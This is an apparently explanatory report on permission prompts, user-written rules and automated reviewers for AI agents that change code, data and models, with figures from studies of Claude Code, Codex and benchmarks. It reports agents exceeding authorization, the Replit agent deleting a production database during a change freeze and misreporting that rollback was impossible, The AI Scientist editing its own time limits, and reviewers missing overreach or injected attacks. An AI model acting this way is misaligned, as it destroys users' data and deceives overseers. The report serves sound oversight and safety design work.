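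Each improvement has helped less than one might hope, which counts against the reply. The testers still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. At a catch rate of 17%, the checkpoint in the earlier calculation with a loss of 500 would still produce a net loss. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their better display sped people up but did not help them catch more mistakes. They also cite a study by He and others in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust in the agent. In Yan's simulation of a day's supervision, which Salerno and colleagues describe, people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

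None of this evidence quite tests the proposal. Even early in a session, the tester expects dozens more prompts, and nobody in the Microsoft studies was deciding whether to authorize a deletion. The missing experiment would give people a few well-presented requests over several weeks of real work, including a dangerous one, and compare their catch rate with that of people who see every command.

Such a checkpoint could also make people think before they see the agent's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing cognitive forcing functions, which require a person to engage with a question before accepting a recommendation. In the forecasting example, the harness could prompt the analyst to enter how many dates the deletion should affect before it shows her the count. If she enters nine and the count then shows rows disappearing on every date in the table, she is very likely to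 notice the problem. She would tire of answering such questions for every command, so this could work only if the questions were rare.

Anthropic also still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, in the same announcement that reports the testers' 13.6%. That advice is consistent with the experiment if people review a single important change more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. It also makes sense if they are no more attentive than the testers but the possible loss is large enough to justify the review.

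## Rules set in advance and automated reviewers

If people miss most of the dangerous requests they see, a company can try asking them less often. It can write standing rules to settle in advance how to handle a whole kind of action, or have an automated reviewer decide on each action.

### Rules that people write

Many programmers already write standing rules, often very broad ones. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Other people distrust such rules, and in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each request.

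In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested rules about the consequences of actions rather than specific commands. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary to do what the participant had asked and 7 were overreach, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages.

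One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up a travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without a request for approval.

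| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Overreach approved when asked (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |
| Time spent (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

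The rules themselves let few actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they still made most decisions in response to prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. If they had approved prompts at the same rate as the group that saw every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did.

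It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved so much more. Selection may explain part of the gap in approval rates, because anyone who chose "never" for private data received no prompts about it, leaving more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain the lower blocking rate, which was calculated across everyone. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, because the group with rules saw fewer prompts than the first group. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Yan couldn't test this, because the groups also differed in when they made decisions and which actions they saw. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to the group with rules, although the differences were slightly larger (25.0 and 19.0 points) among the 94 participants from the first round.

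An action that the user approves is also no longer overreach in the usual sense, because the approval authorizes it. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm their flight approved it, and they may have welcomed the help. Participants in this group also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions after saying, before the task, that the assistant should never do that sort of thing, and those approvals are harder to defend. The participants had no real money or messages at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

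Participants in the second group saw only ten prompts, seven of which were overreach, and still approved 46% of the overreach. This is some evidence about whether people judge better when they see fewer prompts, but seeing ten in two minutes is very different from seeing a few in a week.

### How broad a rule should be

A "never" rule works well if the user would object to everything it covers. Ten participants chose "never" for private data, and their rules blocked 20 overreach actions and no actions necessary for the task. The other six "never" rules blocked 11 overreach actions but also 11 necessary ones, because a rule against sending anything also blocks the reply to a dinner invitation.

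Narrower rules would cause fewer such mistakes, but people rarely want to write dozens of them. Software could instead derive them from people's decisions. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users. Yan describes one of the assistants as turning a single decision into a broader rule. The tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

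Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking the agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Often only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. If she says yes to a cousin, the resulting rule could cover that cousin, everyone in her contacts, or anyone who asks about the reunion. Her answer fits all three, so the agent has to guess or ask a second question. Brigham and colleagues found that users' input can greatly strengthen privacy and security, but that no single design was best in every situation.

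Yan suggests that the software wait until the user has approved several messages to the same person, then propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

A rule also needs software that recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's description and assigns the tool to categories such as deleting or spending. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. The classifier labels tools, not individual calls, so it can't distinguish a harmless query from a deletion if the analyst's agent uses one database tool for both.

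### How Claude Code's reviewer works

An automated reviewer can judge each call separately. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action passes through up to four steps. Anthropic described them in March:

1. *Allow lists.* The harness immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. It sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
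2. *File edits.* Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. *A fast filter.* A model considers every other action and answers only whether to block it. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. *A slower second look.* If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

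The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which might contain malicious instructions from a web page. The reviewer got worse at detecting overreach when Anthropic included this material. Removing the user's messages as well made it miss even less overreach, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

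The reviewer's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In the forecasting example, the reviewer would receive the analyst's question about her forecasts, then a delete command, and should block the command. But if she had written "clean up the duplicates", the command would look authorized. The reviewer would have little chance of noticing that it also erases real sales, because the evidence is in the query results. The reviewer is much better at judging whether she asked for a deletion than whether the deletion is correct. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work in a code project.

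When the reviewer blocks an action, the harness sends the reason to the agent, which can look for a safer way to continue or ask the user. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the reviewer caught the agent choosing a role with full administrative control. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns control to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

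Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March, Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases of overreach.

| | Harmless actions blocked (%) | Overreach missed (%) |
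|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Filter and second look | 0.4 | 17 |

In a run with 1,000 harmless tool calls, the second look reduces the expected number of false blocks from 85 to 4, but it also more than doubles the amount of overreach the reviewer misses. A false block usually just makes the agent try another approach, so Anthropic could have accepted more false blocks to catch more overreach.

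The miss rate is also uncertain. With 52 cases, 17% is about nine misses, and the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample doesn't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user may write "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent may overwrite the project's shared history, which the user didn't mention. In other cases, the reviewer treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

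In the comparison of real sessions described earlier, unrequested harm was less common with auto mode than with manual approval at every level of severity. Serious harm occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions examined and 6.3% of the manual approval sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may work on more sensitive systems.

The comparison is also limited to flagged sessions. Suppose that six out of 1,000 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and that the safety system flags all of these. If it flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though harm is equally common in both. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its system flagged in each mode, so its figures can't rule this out.

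Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions hidden in content could make an agent do serious harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so most of that protection came from the models. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex made a larger difference, reducing the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

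### Requests with more than one possible target

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode carried out in April. The benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The requests are often vaguely worded, and the items the user is entitled to change are mixed with similar ones the agent should leave alone.

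The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took or attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%. This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it did review, auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

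One kind of task, clearing out stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be 64%. Another model judged which actions were authorized, although a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work. Both results could well be right, because a force-push is easy to spot, whereas in their study the wrong job might differ from the right one only in its name. The reviewer would often need the results of the agent's queries to tell the two jobs apart, and it doesn't receive them.

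The reviewer also blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it did not get much better at distinguishing actions it should block from those it should allow. Its false-block rate rose from 9.2% on low-impact systems to 34.8% on high-impact ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

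Auto mode has changed since April, so these results may no longer apply to its reviewer. But *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study from October, found that file operations allowed inside the working folder still skip the reviewer. A company that keeps important records as files in that folder therefore needs another safeguard, such as backups or running the agent under an account that can't change them.

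### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, reviews far fewer actions. When Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, the request goes to a second agent, which weighs the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effect (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

One example covers 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

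The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. OpenAI presents this as a measure of usability, and it's a good one, since it shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that employees would approve. But if employees sometimes approve requests without reading them, the reviewer may be repeating some of their mistakes. The evidence on safety comes from a separate test, in which the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

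Auto-review's protection also depends on what the company allows inside the sandbox. If the sandbox already allows a deletion, Auto-review never receives a request to approve it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox.

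### A reviewer that can also ask

Safety Sentry, the reviewing model that Chen and colleagues trained, can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Asking is for actions that are fine if the user wants them and harmful if she doesn't, which a reviewer that can only allow or block can't handle well. The model should ask if a payment has no amount, if two files have the same name, or if a third person is said to have given permission. It should refuse to leak data or destroy audit records, whatever the user wants. Adjusting its threshold can't turn a refusal into an approval.

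Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on 9,203 proposed actions. About half came from software they ran themselves, including a patient records system and a password manager, and the rest came from existing benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action. The researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set.

Safety Sentry chose the right response 91.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model tested. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test cases. Its lead shrank to nine decisions out of 198 on the email service left out of its training, a difference that could be due to chance.

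Safety Sentry's advantage was larger when the right answer depended on a note about the user. For example, a cautious user may want to confirm a kind of change that another user has already approved. When such a note reversed the right answer, Safety Sentry was correct 87.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Safety Sentry did worse when the notes contradicted each other or were out of date, letting through 12% of the actions it should have asked about, roughly twice the rate with clear notes.

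Asking helps only if the user gives a considered answer. In Yan's experiment, the model passed every overreach action to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Whether to replace the person

According to Trębacz and colleagues, users who tire of approval prompts switch to full access, write very broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. An automated reviewer checks the five-hundredth command as thoroughly as the first, and in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers it caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. It also lets an agent work overnight, when nobody is there to approve its actions.

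The earlier formula for a checkpoint's value gives a rough estimate of this. Suppose again that one action in a hundred is harmful, that a harmful action causes a loss of 500, and that a good action is worth 20. A reviewer with Anthropic's March error rates is worth about +4.1 per action if it costs almost nothing to run. Review by the attentive person was worth only +2.9, despite catching slightly more harmful actions, because each request took up time and more of the refusals were mistaken.

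With AmPermBench's overall error rates, the same reviewer is worth about −3.0 if every false block loses the full benefit of the action, or +0.8 if the agent usually finds another way and loses only 1. A company therefore needs to know how its requests are worded to tell whether the reviewer will help. The March figures are a better guide if its engineers usually name the exact branch or job, while AmPermBench's are better if they write requests like "clean up the old ones".

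Vague consent is also the main argument for keeping a person in the approval process. When the analyst writes "clean up the duplicates", only she knows whether she meant the table or just the training data. A better automated reviewer could notice the ambiguity, but it would still have to ask her.

Automated reviewers also make it harder to decide who is accountable. If the analyst approves a deletion and finance loses its records, finance knows who made the decision. If an automated reviewer allows the deletion, the analyst may only have accepted the default mode, and Anthropic wrote most of the reviewer's instructions. The reviewer can record a reason, but nobody can hold it responsible. A person who approves an action without reading it can be held responsible, but hasn't exercised any judgement. A company could avoid some of these problems by deciding beforehand who is responsible for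 what an agent does to each system, including actions that no person approves.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

A company can follow this advice without going back to manual approval for every action. In auto mode, the user's permission rules apply before the automated review, except for very broad rules, which the harness sets aside. A company can therefore require a person's approval for deletions from production databases and leave routine commands to the reviewer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar set-up, which combines Auto-review with a mandatory sandbox and network rules that allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

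How much a person's check adds depends on how carefully they read. Suppose the automated reviewer misses 17% of harmful deletions, and a person checks each one it allows. If the person is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and their mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, 14.7% of all harmful deletions still go ahead. If the person catches nine in ten of those the reviewer missed, only 1.7% do. The real figures are probably higher, because the testers refused even fewer of the commands that the automated reviewer had missed, and people may be less inclined to question a deletion when they know a reviewer has already allowed it.

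## Agents that change data and models

A careful reviewer may stop a command to delete a production table because it looks dangerous. But agents that work on data and models can also do harm with commands that look ordinary and finish without an error. Companies already give agents a lot of this work. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that proposes changes to the models that rank advertisements, writes the code, trains the new versions and analyses the results. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving car company, runs research agents overnight, which have code changes ready for review by morning.

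### Mistakes that produce no error message

Suppose the agent in the forecasting example has removed the surplus rows and now adds a column that shows whether each product was on promotion. To do this, it joins two tables, matching each sale to the promotion for that shop, product and day. If a shop ran both a discount and a loyalty offer on kettles that day, each kettle sale matches both promotions and appears twice in the result. The table then has surplus rows again, even though the database reports that the join succeeded.

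A filter can also remove the wrong rows without raising an error. If the agent excludes online sales by keeping only rows whose channel is not "online", it loses every row with a missing channel too, because SQL treats a comparison with a missing value as unknown rather than true.

Counting the rows before and after would reveal both mistakes, but other mistakes leave the count unchanged. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task is to label when a walking fruit fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air. The data may pass between Python, which numbers the first item zero, and MATLAB, which numbers it one. If an agent ignores the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

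In another task, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. Its answer fell within the accepted range only because that fly happened to be close to the average. The researchers thought the agent had succeeded until they reviewed how it had reached the answer and found the shortcut.

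Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Instead of reading everything, the laboratory's lead researcher relied on a simple plot of the fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has already gone wrong. The analyst could plot daily sales and check that the peak falls on the day she knows was busiest, or compare each shop's total with finance's figures. Such checks can miss small errors, since a shift of one frame is too small to see in the leg plot.

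The laboratory examined its agents' work after running them, so the fieldwork shows what kinds of mistakes a reviewer has to find, but not how many a checkpoint would stop.

### How the damage spreads

Other people and programs read the sales table, so a mistake in it soon reaches finance's reports and the next forecast. Some of the effects can remain even after the table is corrected. If the agent erases real kettle sales, the retrained model predicts too little demand, the shops order too few kettles and run out, and next month's data show low sales because the shops had none left to sell. Restoring the deleted rows doesn't correct those later figures, and the next model will learn from them. The backup may also be gone by the time somebody notices. It is much better to catch the mistake before anything else reads the table.

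Training is different because the company pays for a run before anyone knows whether it was worthwhile. A short trial run gives the analyst some evidence beforehand. Suppose a full run costs $2,000, one set-up in five contains a fault, and a $20 trial on a small part of the data reveals three quarters of these faults. The trial saves 0.2 × 0.75 × 2,000, or $300, on average. It won't reveal faults that appear only after days of training, so the full run also needs a spending limit.

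Software that the agent can't change should enforce that limit. Passi and Singh describe Sakana AI's tests of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The way an experiment measures success needs the same protection. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a research agent, described in *AutoResearchClaw*, whose experiments report their results only through a read-only program, so the code the agent writes can't redefine the measurement.

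### Which steps need a checkpoint

The agent can do most of the repair in the forecasting example without approval. It can read the tables, clean a copy and train a small trial model on that copy, as long as it stays within a budget and doesn't expose confidential data. Four other steps require approval.

| Step | What the analyst should see | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting rows | The exact command, a count by date, and samples of the rows that would go and of similar rows that would stay | A backup that somebody has tested |
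| Overwriting a table | Row counts and totals before and after, the columns that change, and who else reads the table | The old version, kept under another name |
| Starting a costly training run | The result of a trial run, the maximum cost, and the conditions for stopping early | None for money already spent |
| Deploying a model | The errors of the old and new models, by shop and type of product | The old model, ready to switch back on |

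Overwriting is easier to miss than deletion because the command doesn't need to include a delete instruction. The agent may save the result of a query under the name of an existing table, which can change every row and column.

A small random sample of the changes can easily miss rare mistakes. If one in a hundred of the affected rows is wrong, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including a wrong row. A sample is more useful if the harness picks rows where mistakes are likely, such as those for the first and last of the nine dates, or for days when a shop ran two promotions.

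Checking only the average result before deployment can miss a problem, because the new model may forecast better overall but much worse for shops that opened this year. Meta's agent breaks its results down by segment for this reason. Gao and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes promoted a new model after one training run, when the results varied enough between runs that it should have repeated the training. An automatic rule that repeats the training in such cases reduced the problem. The analyst could go further and run both models for a week while the shops continue to order using the old one's forecasts.

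Some of these checks don't need a person. The harness can reliably block any join that increases the number of sales rows, at any hour. The analyst is needed for questions whose right answer no one has written down, such as whether sales with a blank channel belong in the training data.

### How existing systems place their checkpoints

Developers seem to agree broadly about which actions need human approval. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent loops, which are written specifications for work that an agent repeats. It found human approval steps in 36% of them, concentrated on actions that were destructive, financial, external or in production. The paper argues that people trust plausible plans too readily, so approval has to come at the irreversible step.

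At Meta, an engineer can approve, change or end an agent's work at four points. She first approves the agent's idea or replaces it with her own, then confirms the list of experiments and the computing budget. After the training runs, she confirms the results and the statistics. Finally, she revises the agent's proposal and sends it through the company's standard review.

None of these four reviews comes between writing the code and starting the full training run. The agent edits a separate copy of the code, runs automatic tests and a short trial, and then submits the job. If a subtle fault passes the tests, the engineer would discover it only from the results, after Meta has paid for the run. Skipping review at this stage is reasonable if the budget she approved is small enough to lose, and it saves her from reading code for every experiment.

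Gao and colleagues report that the agent completed several times as many rounds of experiments per engineer-week as the older process, and that its proposals passed review at a much higher rate. Reviewers praised the statistical analysis and the clear record of failed ideas, which make a proposal easier to check but could also make a reviewer more willing to trust it. Meta didn't test the agent without its checkpoints, so the results don't show how much the checkpoints contributed.

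*NORA* (2026) presents an agent for research on geographical data that pauses at nine points, including before large downloads and before replacing real data with synthetic data. It makes sense to pause before the replacement, because an agent that can't obtain a dataset may invent one to continue the analysis, and the resulting charts would look normal.

PegasusAI Studio lets researchers build and run scientific workflows (sets of linked computing jobs) on shared clusters. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy for the system's agent. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes for the user to make. At "approve", the default, it can make changes and run commands, but some of these actions need the user's confirmation. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation, but the developers have not yet moved any kind of action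 to this level.

By default, the agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because a change to its own settings could loosen its permissions. It also has to ask before every workflow submission, which is the costly step, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Because the agent can overwrite data files without asking, a researcher whose data folder contains the only copy of her measurements should make the originals read-only.

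The agent also runs under the user's own identity, so it can't use a cluster or allocation that she can't. This limits the damage it can do on shared machines and shows who is responsible for each job, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that her permissions allow.

In one case, the agent helped reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole M87. The first two runs on the shared cluster failed because three of the four software packages they needed were missing. The agent found the cause in the logs, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then finished less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two messages.

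This shows that approval doesn't have to slow a repair down much. The Studio records whether a failed workflow succeeds after the agent's advice, and Thareja and colleagues plan to use such records to decide which actions can go ahead without approval. The records would be good evidence about repairing crashes but much weaker evidence about whether the results are right, because a run with no failed jobs can still contain a silent error. So far, the system's users have mostly been its developers and their collaborators, and no one has run a controlled comparison.

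### The Replit deletion and the training jobs

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

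According to SFist (2025), Lemkin's screenshots show the agent admitting that it had ignored a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" and saying that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. As with Yue's inbox, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. But the agent was supposed to stop and didn't, and whatever form the freeze took, the agent could still delete data from the database.

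The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back. He tried anyway and recovered it. He told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account. The person approving a deletion therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's word that a backup exists or works. The harness can test the backup by restoring a few rows before the deletion runs.

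Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the strongest safeguard, because an agent connected only to a development database can't delete production data even if it ignores every instruction. Rollback limits the loss when something goes wrong. The planning mode protects users only while they are using it.

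In the other case, during a long session on Anthropic's own computing clusters, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train models. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic doesn't estimate the loss, which would depend largely on how recently the jobs had saved their progress. If 500 GPUs at $3 an hour had last saved three days earlier, the deletion would have wasted $108,000 of computing. With hourly saves, it would have wasted at most $1,500. Frequent saves can greatly reduce the loss, whether a person or software reviews the commands.

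The case is one of three successes that Anthropic chose to describe, and Anthropic doesn't say alongside it how many similar commands the reviewer missed. A model stopped the deletion, so the case isn't evidence that a person would have. Both incidents also involved openly destructive commands, and a reviewer who would have refused either of them might still approve the faulty promotion join.

### Whether human input improves the work

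*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gave people and an agent a shared notebook and text editor. In 50 sessions of data analysis, the joint result beat the one from an agent working alone 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 62% to 86%). The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current agents need less help.

People mainly posed new questions, while the agent wrote and ran most of the code. The agent working alone had only the opening request, so much of the benefit may have come from people telling the agent what was worth finding out rather than from catching its mistakes.

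The benefit also depended on the user. In tests where another model played the user, GPT-4o working alone completed 99.1% of 110 analysis tasks, with an average score of 0.408 on those it completed. The best collaborative version scored 0.434 but completed only 89.1%. If unfinished tasks count as zero, the averages are 0.404 for the agent alone and 0.387 for the pair. Many failures occurred because the agent ignored the simulated user's messages or asked the same questions again.

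Shao and colleagues also tested a version in which the person and the agent had to take turns. Of the professional data analysts who tried both, 70% preferred to work without turns, although the quality of the results was nearly the same. Forced turns locked the analysts out while the agent worked. Staged approval can avoid this, since the agent can continue with harmless work while a request awaits approval.

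Liu and colleagues tested more directly where to involve people. Their research agent takes a machine-learning question through 23 stages, from reading the literature to writing a paper. They ran it on ten topics with seven patterns of human input, four of which appear in the table. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Human input | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted |
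|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 2 of 8 |
| Three fixed pauses | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 5 of 10 |
| Six chosen decisions | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 7 of 8 |
| Approval at every stage | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 5 of 10 |

Human input at six chosen decisions produced the best papers, and approving every stage was hardly better than pausing three times. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise but no information. With so few papers, the difference in acceptance between the last two rows could be due to chance, although their average scores differ by about two points.

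As in the forecasting example, the timing of the help mattered. Early input made experiments feasible, for instance by cutting a design from 240 combinations to 60, and late input kept the paper's claims in line with its results. Either alone did much worse than both together, because a reviewer who joins only at the end can't supply evidence the experiments didn't produce.

On one topic, human guidance at a well-chosen point helped expose an error that had gone unnoticed. The agent had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data. Working alone, it produced a complete paper in which all eight methods had exactly zero bias. The paper passed an automatic check of its numbers because the zeros were real measurements. In the version with human guidance at six chosen decisions, the agent was told to check whether the methods gave different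 results, and the new experiment found differences.

That check could also have been automatic. The agent's coding instructions already call for a small pilot run that warns if every method scores the same, but the run without human input still ended with identical results. This is a reason to put such a test in the harness and have it block the next stage.

### Whether checkpoints stop harmful changes

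These studies score the quality of a finished analysis or paper, not whether a checkpoint stops harmful changes to data or models, and the two can vary independently. If the analyst refuses the faulty deletion and does nothing else, the checkpoint has saved real sales records, but a study that scored forecasts would find no benefit because the forecasts are as bad as before. A user who suggests an excellent new question may improve the analysis while overlooking a join that has counted some sales twice.

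In the closest evidence, Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, and people in the Microsoft studies missed nearly half of an agent's wrong answers. Neither group had the counts, samples and trial results that would help people judge a change to a table.

A company could test this at little risk on a copy of its own sales table. An agent would propose a mix of sound and faulty changes, with faults such as doubled joins and shifted dates. One group of analysts would see only the command, and a second would also see the row counts, a sample and a plot. In a third group, automatic checks would decide instead of analysts. The company would then count how many faulty changes each group let through to the trained model and how many sound ones it blocked. The third group matters because software can block many of the faults that an analyst can spot from a row count.
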